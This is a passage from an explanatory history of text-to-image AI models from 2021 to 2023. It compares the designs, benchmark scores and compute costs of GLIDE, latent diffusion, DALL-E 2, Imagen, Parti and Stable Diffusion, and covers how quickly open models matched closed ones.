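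They also tested DALL-E's autoencoder on ImageNet photographs. The FID between the originals and its reconstructions was 32.01, compared with 1.14 for one of their own autoencoders with the same 32-by-32 grid. Compression can't explain the gap, since a version of their autoencoder that stored only 8 bits per position, compared with DALL-E's 13, still scored 1.49. All three were about equally accurate pixel by pixel. DALL-E's missing texture therefore seems to have come largely from the way OpenAI trained its autoencoder. An autoregressive model with a better autoencoder might have closed much of the gap in photorealism with GLIDE.

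### Cross-attention

Latent diffusion brings in the prompt through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues added to the diffusion network at several sizes of its internal grid. Each position in the grid produces a query Q, and each token of the prompt produces a key K and a value V, all of them lists of numbers. The layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the lists. The product QKᵀ measures how relevant each token is to each position, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 100%. Each position then receives the average of the tokens' values according to those weights.

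For example, if the words in the prompt "cat and bird" score 3, 0 and 1 at one position after division by √d, their weights are about 84%, 4% and 11%, so this part of the picture receives mostly information about the cat. *A-STAR* (2023) plots such weights for a latent diffusion picture of a cat and a bird, and the weights for each animal's word are highest where that animal appears.

GLIDE processes the words and the image regions in one attention calculation, which divides its weight between them. Latent diffusion uses a separate attention layer for the words. This layer can take other inputs, provided an encoder can turn them into lists of numbers. Rombach and colleagues also used it to generate scenes from labelled boxes that set the position of each object.

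### How much computation latent diffusion saved

Rombach and colleagues compared several degrees of compression on ImageNet, training each model on a single A100. Models trained on pixels, or on latents with each side halved, learned slowly. Shrinking each side by a factor of 32 lost too much detail, and factors of 4 to 16 worked best. After two million training steps, the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the pixel model's.

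The set-up partly explains that gap. The pixel model processed 7 images per step while the other processed 64, so the pixel model had trained on far fewer images after the same number of steps. But the team got similar results when they gave every model the same amount of computing time, which is the fairer test for researchers with a limited budget.

A second comparison used inpainting, which fills in a missing part of a picture. With the same number of parameters and a compression factor of 4, latent diffusion trained at least 2.7 times as fast as diffusion on pixels. Its FID after six passes through the data was about 15, compared with 24.74 for pixel diffusion. The speed-up was much smaller than the reduction in size, since the latents held 16 times fewer values than the pixels.

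The next table compares latent diffusion with ADM on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Training compute is in V100-days, or days of computation on one V100, an older Nvidia processor. Rombach and colleagues converted their own A100 time by assuming an A100 is 2.2 times as fast as a V100.

| Model, with guidance | Training, V100-days | FID | Images per second on an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 962 | 4.59 | 0.07 |
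| ADM with upsampling | about 350 | about 3.9 | – |
| Latent diffusion, factor 8 | 91 | 8.11 | 1.93 |
| Latent diffusion, factor 4 | 271 | 3.60 | 0.4 |

The factor-4 model had a better FID than the single-stage ADM with 28% of the training compute, and it generated an image in 2.5 seconds instead of 14. It saved far less compute relative to ADM with upsampling, and less still if one counts the 29 V100-days used to train the autoencoder, which bring its total to 300. The factor-8 model took very little compute but was clearly worse. Generating a small image and then enlarging it, as ADM with upsampling does, was therefore another effective way to reduce training compute.

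The FID of 3.60 also dates from April 2022, when Rombach and colleagues revised their paper with a retrained ImageNet model and classifier-free guidance. Their text-to-image results changed even more, because they replaced December's 645-million-parameter model with a 1.45-billion-parameter one that used guidance. They had trained the December model first on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, and then on Conceptual Captions, a smaller set of captioned pictures, where they also tested it. Its FID was 17.01, compared with 22.61 for the best of the larger models they listed, but they called the results preliminary.

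In December 2021, only GLIDE had shown that diffusion models could generate convincing images from a wide range of prompts. Latent diffusion had shown how to reduce the computation such a model needs, and Stable Diffusion used its design in August 2022. Shirvani describes the move from pixels to latents as part of the broader development of diffusion models.

### A restricted release and little publicity

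OpenAI kept the full GLIDE private because it could make convincing fake photographs easy to produce. It released a smaller version with 300 million parameters, trained on a different set of several hundred million images. Nichol and colleagues had first used classifiers to remove pictures of people, violent objects and two hate symbols from that set. The smaller model produced no recognisable images of people when they tested it with prompts designed to get around the filter.

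People who tried the small, filtered model that OpenAI released could not have seen how much better the full model was than DALL-E. Small models often gave objects the wrong attributes, and the filtered one was also worse than an unfiltered model of the same size at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. The Decoder's *OpenAI GLIDE AI image generation on a new level* told readers that they could try the small version online but that it could not draw people.

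Specialist outlets covered GLIDE within days, but the first DALL-E had reached a much wider audience. Synced's *OpenAI Releases GLIDE* (2021), published on 24 December, noted that DALL-E had attracted "widespread mainstream media coverage" in January. A few weeks later, Pease's blog post for the analyst firm Aragon Research, *Catching Up with Generative Computer Vision in the New Year* (2022), called GLIDE an "exciting but easy-to-miss development".

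Even some specialists seem to have missed the shift to diffusion. In VentureBeat's *Two years after DALL-E debut, its inventor is surprised by impact*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face recalled that when DALL-E 2 came out, diffusion was a breakthrough that most people working in the area "did not see". This is one person's recollection, and Mitchell may have meant that they hadn't predicted it, not that they hadn't noticed it. But the papers with the key results had been public for more than three months when DALL-E 2 came out.

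## DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti, April to June 2022

Between April and June 2022, OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, and Google presented Imagen and Parti. DALL-E 2 astonished the public, although OpenAI's raters found its images no more realistic than those of GLIDE, which the company had published four months earlier. A large language model helped Imagen follow difficult prompts better than DALL-E 2. Parti reached about the same FID as Imagen without diffusion.

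### How DALL-E 2 turns a caption into an image

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that captures much of its content and style. DALL-E 2 predicts from the caption which embedding a suitable picture would have, then generates a picture to fit that embedding. OpenAI's paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, calls the system unCLIP because generating a picture from an embedding reverses what CLIP's encoder does.

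The part that predicts the embedding is the prior, and the part that draws the picture is the decoder. If y is the caption, z the image embedding and x the picture, then

P(x | y) = P(z | y) × P(x | z, y)

The prior supplies the first factor and the decoder the second.

The prior is itself a diffusion model, with a billion parameters, that removes noise from embeddings instead of pictures. It turns random numbers into an embedding in 64 steps, using the caption and CLIP's embedding of it. The program generates two embeddings this way and keeps the one that better matches the text. OpenAI also tried an autoregressive prior, which reduces the embedding from 1,024 numbers to 319, rounds them and predicts them one after another. The diffusion prior took less computation to train and did better in human comparisons.

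DALL-E 2 could work without a prior because CLIP gives a caption and a matching picture similar embeddings. Passing the caption's embedding straight to the decoder produced reasonable pictures but about doubled the FID. A decoder trained on caption embeddings from the start did much better. Raters preferred a small version of the full system to that decoder in 57.0% of comparisons for photorealism and 53.1% for caption match, so the prior brought only a modest gain.

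The decoder is GLIDE's 3.5-billion-parameter model, adapted to take the image embedding as well as the caption. It makes a 64-by-64-pixel picture. Two smaller diffusion models, which receive no text, enlarge the picture to 256 by 256 and then 1024 by 1024. The prior, the decoder and the enlarging models learned from the same 250 million image-text pairs as DALL-E and GLIDE.

Embeddings also let users alter existing pictures. If CLIP encodes a painting and the decoder generates several images from that embedding, the images keep the subject and style but differ in detail. To turn a photograph of a Victorian house into one of a modern house, the program shifts the photograph's embedding part of the way in the direction from the old description to the new one.

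### No more realistic than GLIDE

OpenAI's raters compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE on MS-COCO captions. For photorealism and caption match, they saw one image from each model. For diversity, they saw two grids of 16 images made from the same caption and chose the more varied one. The table gives DALL-E 2's win rates with 95% confidence intervals and the corresponding approximate Elo leads.

| Raters judged | DALL-E 2's win rate against GLIDE | Elo lead |
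|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | 48.9% ± 3.1 | −8 |
| Caption match | 45.3% ± 3.0 | −33 |
| Diversity | 70.5% ± 2.8 | 151 |

The interval for photorealism runs from 45.8% to 52.0%, so the raters found no clear difference between DALL-E 2 and GLIDE. Even the top of that range would put DALL-E 2 only 14 points ahead, whereas GLIDE had led DALL-E by about 330 points, even when CLIP selected DALL-E's images. On everyday scenes, the big gain in realism from DALL-E to DALL-E 2 had therefore already arrived with GLIDE in December 2021. DALL-E 2 was slightly worse than GLIDE at matching captions, by more than the margin of error.

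DALL-E 2's advantage in diversity comes from the prior. With the prompt "a green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table", stronger guidance made GLIDE's pictures converge on similar colours, sizes and camera angles. In DALL-E 2, the prior produces an image embedding that fixes most of these features before the decoder starts, so stronger guidance of the decoder improves the lighting and shadows without making the scenes more alike.

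OpenAI had chosen the sampling settings for GLIDE and DALL-E 2 to score well on an automatic predictor of photorealism, and weaker guidance could have made GLIDE's images more varied. The team therefore tested GLIDE at several guidance strengths. At a guidance scale of 2, GLIDE came very close to DALL-E 2 in realism and caption match, but its images were still less varied.

### What the ratings leave out

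MS-COCO ratings don't reflect much of what made DALL-E 2 impressive. Its pictures have sixteen times as many pixels as GLIDE's, which matters a lot to someone who wants an illustration but may matter much less to raters deciding which of two kitchen pictures looks more like a photograph.

MS-COCO captions also describe ordinary photographs, while OpenAI's showcase included a portrait of Salvador Dalí with a half-robotic face and a corgi's head as an exploding nebula. OpenAI tested DALL-E 2 and GLIDE on 512 artistic captions written by its language model GPT-3. But a program trained to predict how people rate the beauty of photographs scored the images, so the test doesn't show which model's art people preferred. Stronger guidance raised both models' scores, but only GLIDE's images became less varied.

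The DALL-E 2 that the public saw was also a different model from the one in the ratings. For the production version, which made the showcase images, OpenAI modified the design, trained for longer and used a larger dataset filtered for aesthetic quality and safety. This version may well have made more attractive pictures than GLIDE, and perhaps more realistic ones. But the ratings show that adding a prior and CLIP embeddings to GLIDE didn't, by itself, make everyday scenes look more realistic.

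Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried the deployed system in April and called its visual quality "stunning". They praised how well it applied many artistic styles, and were particularly impressed that it could show a scene from above when asked. They also thought that an amateur with loose requirements could make a striking image with very little effort, which MS-COCO ratings do not measure.

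### Colours, spelling and relations

DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at matching colours to objects. Asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube", it often mixed up the colours. OpenAI suspected that CLIP's embedding doesn't record which property belongs to which object. When the team encoded pictures of such scenes with CLIP and had the decoder redraw them, the decoder also swapped colours. The information was therefore missing or unusable even when the system started from a correct picture. OpenAI had kept GLIDE's direct connection to the caption, hoping it would help, but it made little difference.

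DALL-E 2 also spelled poorly, and a prompt for a sign reading "deep learning" produced jumbled letters. CLIP's embedding may not record exact spelling. The model also receives the caption as tokens, which can stand for whole words or parts of words, so it has to learn separately how to write each one. Complicated scenes such as Times Square lacked detail, probably because the decoder composes the picture at only 64 by 64 pixels.

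Marcus and colleagues wrote 14 prompts to probe suspected weaknesses and generated ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but no prompt produced ten. When they asked for a donkey and an octopus holding a rope while a cat jumped over it, every picture had the rope, the donkey, the cat and something with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right. No picture of an old man talking to his parents showed two people older than him. However, when asked for a maple tree in New England in January, the system drew a bare tree, although the prompt didn't mention leaves.

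Marcus and colleagues point out that the right measure depends on the use. An artist who can choose the best of ten pictures needs only one success, while a safety-critical system must be right nearly every time. Examples on social media were selected the way an artist would select them, so even accurate ones could give a poor idea of how reliably the system followed a prompt.

*Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022) reports that DALL-E 2 often failed to depict even very simple relations between objects. The paper argues that combining familiar things in new ways, like a radish in a tutu walking a poodle, is different from applying the rules that relate them. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) found that the later DALL-E 3 did better but was still unreliable with many objects and relations.

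### How Imagen works

GLIDE's text encoder and CLIP had both learned from text paired with images, but far more text exists without images. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* describes how Google's team instead processed Imagen's captions with the encoder of T5-XXL, a language model that had learned to restore damaged passages in about 800 gigabytes of text. This encoder has 4.6 billion parameters, more than the 3 billion in Imagen's diffusion models combined. The team kept its weights frozen while Imagen trained, so they could process all the captions once in advance.

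As in GLIDE, each region of the picture can draw on every token of the caption. Condensing the caption into a single list of numbers gave noticeably worse results. The team also trained two otherwise similar models, one with T5-XXL and one with CLIP's text encoder. Their automatic scores on MS-COCO were similar, but on harder prompts raters thought the T5-XXL model's images matched the captions better in all 11 categories. T5-XXL had evidently learned things about long or unusual sentences from text alone that CLIP had not learned from captions.

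Imagen generates pictures with a cascade of three diffusion models. The first, with 2 billion parameters, makes a 64-by-64 image, and the other two enlarge it to 256 by 256 and then 1024 by 1024. All three take the caption as input. During training, Imagen's developers added varying amounts of noise to the small images and gave the enlarging models the noise level as an input. This taught them to correct flaws in a small image instead of copying them, and to rely more on the caption. The developers trained Imagen on about 860 million image-text pairs, compared with 250 million for GLIDE.

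Imagen also uses stronger guidance than earlier systems, which makes images match their captions better but can spoil the colours. At each step, the network estimates the finished picture, whose pixel values should lie between −1 and 1. Strong guidance pushes many of them outside this range, and the errors build up because each step starts from the previous estimate. The simplest fix, cutting off every value at −1 or 1, leaves large areas fully saturated and loses detail.

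Imagen's remedy, dynamic thresholding, finds a value s such that nearly all the pixel values, for example 99.5% of them, lie between −s and s. If s is greater than 1, it cuts the values off at −s and s and divides everything by s. Suppose s is 2 and three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8. Simply cutting the values off at 1 gives 0.8, 1 and 1, so the second and third pixels become identical. Dynamic thresholding gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, which keeps all three distinct. The Imagen team found that this made strongly guided pictures much more realistic.

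### Imagen against real photographs

The Imagen team compared the model's images with MS-COCO photographs using 200 randomly chosen captions. They kept only raters who answered at least 80% of the control questions correctly, which left 73 ratings per image for realism and 51 for caption match.

Raters judged Imagen's picture of an everyday scene more realistic than the photograph 39.5% of the time, which puts Imagen about 74 Elo points behind real photographs. Much of that gap came from pictures of people. When the caption didn't mention people, raters chose Imagen's picture 43.9% of the time, which puts it about 43 points behind.

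For caption match, raters saw one picture at a time and said whether the caption described it accurately. "Yes" counted as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. Imagen averaged 91.4 and the real photographs 91.9, a difference within the margin of error. MS-COCO captions are short and describe common scenes, so this result is weak evidence of how Imagen handles difficult prompts. The test could also hardly distinguish a better model from Imagen, because Imagen already scored about as well as the photographs.

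### DrawBench

The prompts in DrawBench, the Imagen team's harder test, fall into 11 categories. Some test a single ability, with prompts such as "a black apple and a green backpack" for colours or "five cars on the street" for counting. Others cover written text or conflicting ideas, such as a horse riding an astronaut. For each prompt, a rater saw eight random images from each of two models and chose which set had better image quality and which matched the caption better, or expressed no preference. Each category had 25 raters.

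Overall, raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2, GLIDE, latent diffusion and VQGAN+CLIP on both questions. The paper shows the overall shares as bars without printed percentages, so we can't convert them to Elo precisely. It does give the number of categories Imagen won against DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, OpenAI's two systems.

| Imagen's opponent | Categories won, image quality | Categories won, caption match |
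|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 11 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| GLIDE | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Imagen's largest leads over DALL-E 2 were in colours, positions, written text, long descriptions and a set of prompts from the first DALL-E paper. These include the weaknesses that OpenAI had reported in DALL-E 2. The Imagen team also confirmed that GLIDE was considerably better than DALL-E 2 at giving objects the right colours.

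This comparison used the public version of DALL-E 2, so it is some indirect evidence of whether the production model was well ahead of GLIDE. Imagen won about as many categories against DALL-E 2 as against GLIDE, which doesn't suggest a large gap. But the counts don't reflect the margin of each win, so DALL-E 2 could have come much closer to Imagen than GLIDE did without changing them.

DrawBench also put DALL-E 2 at some disadvantage. One category consists of prompts that Marcus and colleagues had written to expose its weaknesses, and another of difficult prompts from a DALL-E 2 forum on Reddit. The Imagen team built both the benchmark and the winning model. But Imagen led in image quality in all 11 categories, so those two can't explain its lead. Google was still using DrawBench for Imagen 3, a later model whose overall rating of 1,068 Elo was only 15 points above that of its closest rival,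 Stable Diffusion 3, according to *Google Imagen 3 Raises the Bar*.

### Parti, without diffusion

A month after Imagen, another Google team showed that the first DALL-E's autoregressive approach could still compete. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented Parti, a 20-billion-parameter model that treats the task like machine translation, with the caption as the source sentence and the image's tokens as the translation.

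Parti uses the same grid size and number of possible tokens as DALL-E, but its autoencoder, which converts between pictures and tokens, is much better. It keeps more texture because its training included a discriminator and a comparison of image features, as in latent diffusion. After training a small autoencoder to define the tokens, the team trained a decoder with about 600 million parameters to turn them into sharper pictures. A small additional network enlarges the result to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

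DALL-E put the caption and the image into one sequence for a single transformer. Parti uses a text encoder to read the caption and a larger decoder to predict the image tokens, an arrangement that gave better pictures in early tests. The team first trained the encoder on ordinary text and on matching images with text, but this helped only marginally. The small gain contrasts with Imagen's reliance on a language model, although Parti's encoder kept changing during image training and lost some of its general language ability.

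Parti applies guidance, which had greatly helped GLIDE, to tokens. The transformer scores each possible token with and without the caption, and Parti exaggerates the difference, as GLIDE does with its two noise estimates. This favours tokens that fit the caption over those that are just common in pictures. Yu and colleagues found that guidance greatly improved caption match on difficult prompts. They thanked the Imagen team for sharing its findings on guidance before publication, so the two projects were not fully independent. Parti also makes 16 pictures for each prompt and ranks them with a separate model, whereas DALL-E had used 512.

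Parti's zero-shot FID was 7.23 and Imagen's was 7.27, effectively a tie. Yu and colleagues didn't have people compare the two systems, so the claim that Parti matched Imagen rests mainly on FID. Even so, Parti is strong evidence that a model could reach the image quality of 2022 without diffusion.

For human evaluation, the team compared Parti's images with the best-matching pictures that a search program found among the model's roughly 4 billion training images. Five people judged each pair. On MS-COCO captions, the majority preferred Parti's image for realism in 45.2% of pairs and for caption match in 55.2%. These figures aren't comparable with Imagen's 39.5%, because they count majority votes and the competing pictures came from a search.

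### PartiPrompts and what Parti got wrong

Yu and colleagues also wrote PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 prompts. Each prompt is labelled with one of 12 subject categories, such as animals or world knowledge, and one of 11 kinds of difficulty, such as quantity or perspective. DrawBench mixes the two kinds of label, while PartiPrompts separates them, which makes it easier to see whether a model fails because of a prompt's subject or the kind of difficulty it poses. The prompts range from "a rabbit" to a 67-word description of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

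On these imaginative prompts, Parti beat the search program on caption match in 75.9% of pairs, since many of the prompts fit no existing picture. It also won on realism in 63.2% of pairs, even though the search program returned existing pictures. Raters probably marked down those that didn't fit the prompt, even when judging realism, and some may have been drawings. Realism ratings on imaginative prompts therefore need more caution than those on everyday scenes.

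Parti could write short phrases on signs and walls, though often with a few wrong letters. DALL-E 2 could rarely do this. Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind, but when asked for ten red apples, its eight highest-ranked pictures had between six and eleven, and only one had ten. It failed almost completely when a prompt gave numbers for two kinds of object. It also usually chose left or right at random, and tended to draw bananas when asked for a plate without any. Yu and colleagues note that WordsEye, a rule-based program from 2001 that arranged ready-made 3D objects, could handle counting, negation and position precisely, though it could depict far fewer things than Parti, and much less convincingly.

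The team also disclosed how it made its most impressive pictures. They started with a simple prompt, then added or reworded details after seeing the results, and repeated this until the model produced something striking. For example, they tried to combine a sloth in a leather jacket or similarly elaborate costume with a van painted with a cityscape. The model often left the city off the van, but did better when the team requested flowers instead. The showcase pictures therefore represent what a patient user could get from the system, and are better than the average result for a new prompt.

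Most people could not check this with Google's models. Yu and colleagues withheld Parti's code, weights and data. On the Imagen project page, Google Research cited possible misuse and the stereotypes in uncurated web data as reasons for not releasing Imagen's code or a demo. The team's own checks had found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting professions.

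## How quickly open models matched closed ones

OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their best image models private, so outsiders could not run the models on their own computers or build on them. Stable Diffusion, an open model, came out four and a half months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, although DALL-E 2 was still better at following prompts. Direct copies of the closed designs took six to eleven months, and the early ones were poor.

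### Three ways of catching up

Replication lag is the time between a closed model's announcement and the release of an open-weights model of comparable quality. Its length depends on whether "comparable" means using the same published design, matching a score such as FID, or letting users make the same kinds of picture. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, a rebuilt design with a tenth of the parameters may produce poor images, and a model with a different design may suit an illustrator just as well.

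| Closed model | Open model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E, January 2021 | CogView, May 2021 | FID | 4 months |
| DALL-E | DALL-E mini, ruDALL-E and minDALL-E, July to December 2021 | Design, at a much smaller scale | 6 to 11 months |
| GLIDE, December 2021 | Latent diffusion, April 2022 | FID, nearly | 4 months |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Most of what users could do | 4½ months |
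| DALL-E 2 | Karlo, December 2022 | Design | 8 months |
| DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, December 2022 | Preference votes | 8 months |
| Imagen, May 2022 | DeepFloyd IF, April 2023 | Design and FID | 11 months |

The lags start at each closed model's announcement, which often came long before the public could use the model. OpenAI never opened the first DALL-E or the full GLIDE to the public. DALL-E 2 had a waiting list until September 2022, about a month after anyone with a suitable computer could run Stable Diffusion.

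### The copies of DALL-E

CogView had caught up with DALL-E on FID by May 2021. Yu and colleagues list its zero-shot score as 27.1, against about 28 for DALL-E. But CogView took prompts in Chinese, and the open models most like DALL-E for other users came later and were far smaller. DALL-E had 12 billion parameters, while DALL-E mini, by Boris Dayma and collaborators, had 0.4 billion. The Russian bank Sber's ruDALL-E-XL and the Korean company Kakao Brain's minDALL-E each had 1.3 billion. Kakao Brain trained minDALL-E on 14 million image-text pairs, compared with OpenAI's 250 million for DALL-E.

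Yu and colleagues compared Parti with some of these copies, whose scores they took from an earlier evaluation called DALL-Eval. In this test, a captioning model describes each generated image, and a program scores how closely the description matches the original prompt. The table gives the MS-COCO results for one such measure, CIDEr, which counts shared words and phrases and gives more weight to rarer ones.

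| Images | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Random photographs | 4.8 |
| Small open copy of DALL-E | 20.2 |
| ruDALL-E-XL | 38.7 |
| minDALL-E | 48.0 |
| Parti | 83.9 |
| The photographs that the captions describe | 108.3 |

The best copy scored less than half as high as the real photographs. A ranking model chose each Parti image from 16 candidates, which helped its score. Sber built ruDALL-E for Russian prompts, so translation may have reduced its accuracy. The test did not include DALL-E itself, so we can't tell how far behind it the copies were. But the scores show that a model can follow DALL-E's published design and still often fail to draw what the prompt describes.

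DALL-E mini nevertheless became the first text-to-image model that many people tried, because it had a free online demo. In June 2022, its developers renamed it Craiyon at OpenAI's request. Its images were much worse than DALL-E 2's, but most of its users had no access to DALL-E 2. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release* compares Stable Diffusion's demo with DALL-E mini's and predicts a similar rush of users.

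### How LAION built its datasets

By 2022, open developers had access to billions of image-text pairs, up from 14 million. LAION, a German non-profit run largely by volunteers, had published LAION-400M in August 2021. It contained 400 million pairs, as many as OpenAI had used to train CLIP. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a successor with 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

LAION's image-text pairs came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many web pages attach a short text to each image for people who can't see it. LAION's programs collected these pairs and discarded those with very short texts or very small images. Most of the remaining pairs were useless for training, since the text attached to a photograph of a beagle may just be a file name or "click to enlarge".

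LAION filtered image-text pairs with CLIP, keeping only those with a high enough similarity score. The threshold for LAION-400M was 0.3, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For LAION-5B, it was 0.28 for English text and slightly lower for other languages, and only about 12% of some 50 billion candidate pairs passed. This needed no human labelling, but CLIP's errors affected the dataset, because LAION discarded pairs with good captions if CLIP scored them too low.

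LAION published links to the images and their texts, so anyone training a model had to download the images from their original websites. Google, too, included LAION-400M in Parti's training set.

### The release of Stable Diffusion

Patrick Esser of Runway, a creative software company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion. Both had worked on latent diffusion, which Rombach's research group, CompVis, had developed at Heidelberg and Munich. The startup Stability AI supplied the computing power. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also credits LAION and the open-research group EleutherAI, ideas from DALL-E 2 and Imagen, and Katherine Crowson, who had worked on VQGAN+CLIP and was by then Stability AI's lead developer for generative models.

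The final training data came from LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B. A CLIP-based program, trained on people's ratings of images, selected the pictures it predicted people would find more attractive. This filtering probably explains part of the model's appeal, since LAION-5B includes many product shots and badly lit snapshots.

Stability AI said that it had trained Stable Diffusion on its cluster of 4,000 A100 processors over the previous month. Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive, said that training took 150,000 A100-hours on 256 of those processors, or a little over 24 days. He put the market price at about $600,000, which is $4 per A100-hour. The training used about 50 times as much compute as the best latent diffusion model on ImageNet, based on the conversion rate between processors that Rombach and colleagues had used. The $600,000 doesn't include salaries, failed experiments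 or the earlier research.

Stability AI gave just over a thousand researchers access to Stable Diffusion in the second week of August 2022, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day through the company's own service. Stability AI released the model publicly on 22 August. A week later, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that one crucial difference from models like DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing."

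Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, that permits commercial use but makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Anyone who passes the model on must also pass on the licence. The software included a classifier that blocked some unwanted images, and users could adjust it. ETCentric noted that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures.

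The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it fitted on an ordinary gaming card with 8 gigabytes, and it produced a 512-by-512-pixel picture in a few seconds. Its memory requirement was low because it ran diffusion on compressed latents and had only about a billion parameters. Stability AI recommended Nvidia's chips and promised versions for AMD cards and Apple's laptops.

### Was Stable Diffusion as good as DALL-E 2?

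The broadest independent comparison is *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023), in which a team led by Stanford researchers tested 26 models under the same conditions. Their benchmark, HEIM, includes prompts from MS-COCO, DrawBench and PartiPrompts. In the human evaluations, at least five people rated each image.

In HEIM, Lee and colleagues summarise each model with a win rate, which is the share of the other 25 models that it outscored, not a share of side-by-side votes. The table gives the win rates of seven models.

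| Model | Prompt fidelity | Realism | Aesthetics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 97% | 100% | 84% | 99% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 85% | 96% | 84% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69% | 88% | 67% | 67% |
| DeepFloyd IF, largest version | 59% | 56% | 18% | 78% |
| DALL-E mega | 59% | 36% | 54% | 53% |
| DALL-E mini | 44% | 28% | 79% | 49% |
| minDALL-E | 15% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

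"Reasoning" covers counting, spatial relations and similar problems. DALL-E mega is a larger version of DALL-E mini, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 is a version of Stable Diffusion that another developer trained further on photographs.

These shares rank the models but don't show how far apart they are, and a tiny difference in ratings can move a model many places. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is closely related to version 1.4, yet it outscored only 20% of the other models on aesthetics, while version 1.4 outscored 67%. The aesthetics column, which ranks DALL-E mini above Stable Diffusion 1.4, is therefore not very reliable.

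Open models roughly matched closed ones on realism. Stable Diffusion 1.4 outscored 22 of the other 25 models, though neither it nor DALL-E 2 was convincing. Raters gave real photographs an average of 4.48 out of 5 for photorealism, and no model scored above 3. Stable Diffusion did worse than DALL-E 2 on faces, a difficult subject, in *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022). Twenty students rated faces from both models, and DALL-E 2 scored 81.7% to Stable Diffusion's 70.2%.

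DALL-E 2 was better at following prompts. It had the highest human rating for prompt fidelity in HEIM, and it also led among the students on counting, with 65.7% against 54.4%. The two models tied on drawing shapes. *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (2024) found no statistically significant difference in prompt fidelity between them, with a gap of only 0.18 points. DALL-E 2's lead was therefore probably real but too small for a modest survey to detect. DALL-E 2 still struggled with difficult prompts. Its accuracy was only 47.2% in one of HEIM's tests of objects, counts and positions, although that was the highest of any model.

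The evidence on style is contradictory. HEIM reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 outscored 78% of models on art styles and DALL-E 2 only 32%, but also that human raters placed DALL-E 2 third for beauty across those same styles. First place went to Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion that outside developers had trained further on pictures made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Nobody outside OpenAI could adapt DALL-E 2 in this way. If such adaptations are counted, Stable Diffusion had arguably overtaken DALL-E 2 in style by the time of HEIM's tests in 2023.

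Votes on side-by-side images allow a clearer overall comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* shows people two images made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and converts their choices to Elo scores. In September 2026, DALL-E 2 stood at 542 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 455, a gap that means voters would choose DALL-E 2's image about 62% of the time. Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in December 2022, was about level with DALL-E 2 at 548. In HEIM's tests, however, the version of 2.1 used ranked below 1.5 on prompt fidelity. Eight months is a reasonable estimate of how long open models took to match DALL-E 2 on overall preference, but it rests mainly on one leaderboard.

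### Karlo and DeepFloyd IF

Kakao Brain rebuilt DALL-E 2's design, including the prior, and released it as Karlo in December 2022. By then, Stable Diffusion had been available for more than three months, and people had already adapted it into many other versions. Lee and colleagues did not include Karlo in their HEIM benchmark, so it is unclear how close its quality came to DALL-E 2's.

DeepFloyd, a research group backed by Stability AI, copied Imagen's design in its model DeepFloyd IF, using the same frozen T5-XXL text encoder and a similar cascade that starts from a 64-by-64 image. In the largest version, the first diffusion model has 4.3 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in Imagen's. DeepFloyd reported a zero-shot FID of 6.66, better than the 7.27 reported for Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*.

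The open model DeepFloyd IF matched Imagen on FID within eleven months, but its HEIM results give reason to doubt that its pictures were as good. It outscored 78% of the other models on reasoning, where a strong text encoder should help, but only 56% on realism, well behind the older and smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4. Imagen had beaten DALL-E 2 for image quality in every category of DrawBench, while DeepFloyd IF ranked far below DALL-E 2 in HEIM. The two evaluations used different prompts and raters, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that DeepFloyd IF reproduced Imagen's FID score and design more fully than its realism.

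### Why the lags were short

OpenAI's papers on DALL-E and DALL-E 2 and Google's paper on Imagen described the networks, training and guidance in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild the models. Stable Diffusion's main developers needed these papers less than the developers of open copies did, because they had published latent diffusion before DALL-E 2 came out. Their work therefore took longer than the four and a half months between the releases of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

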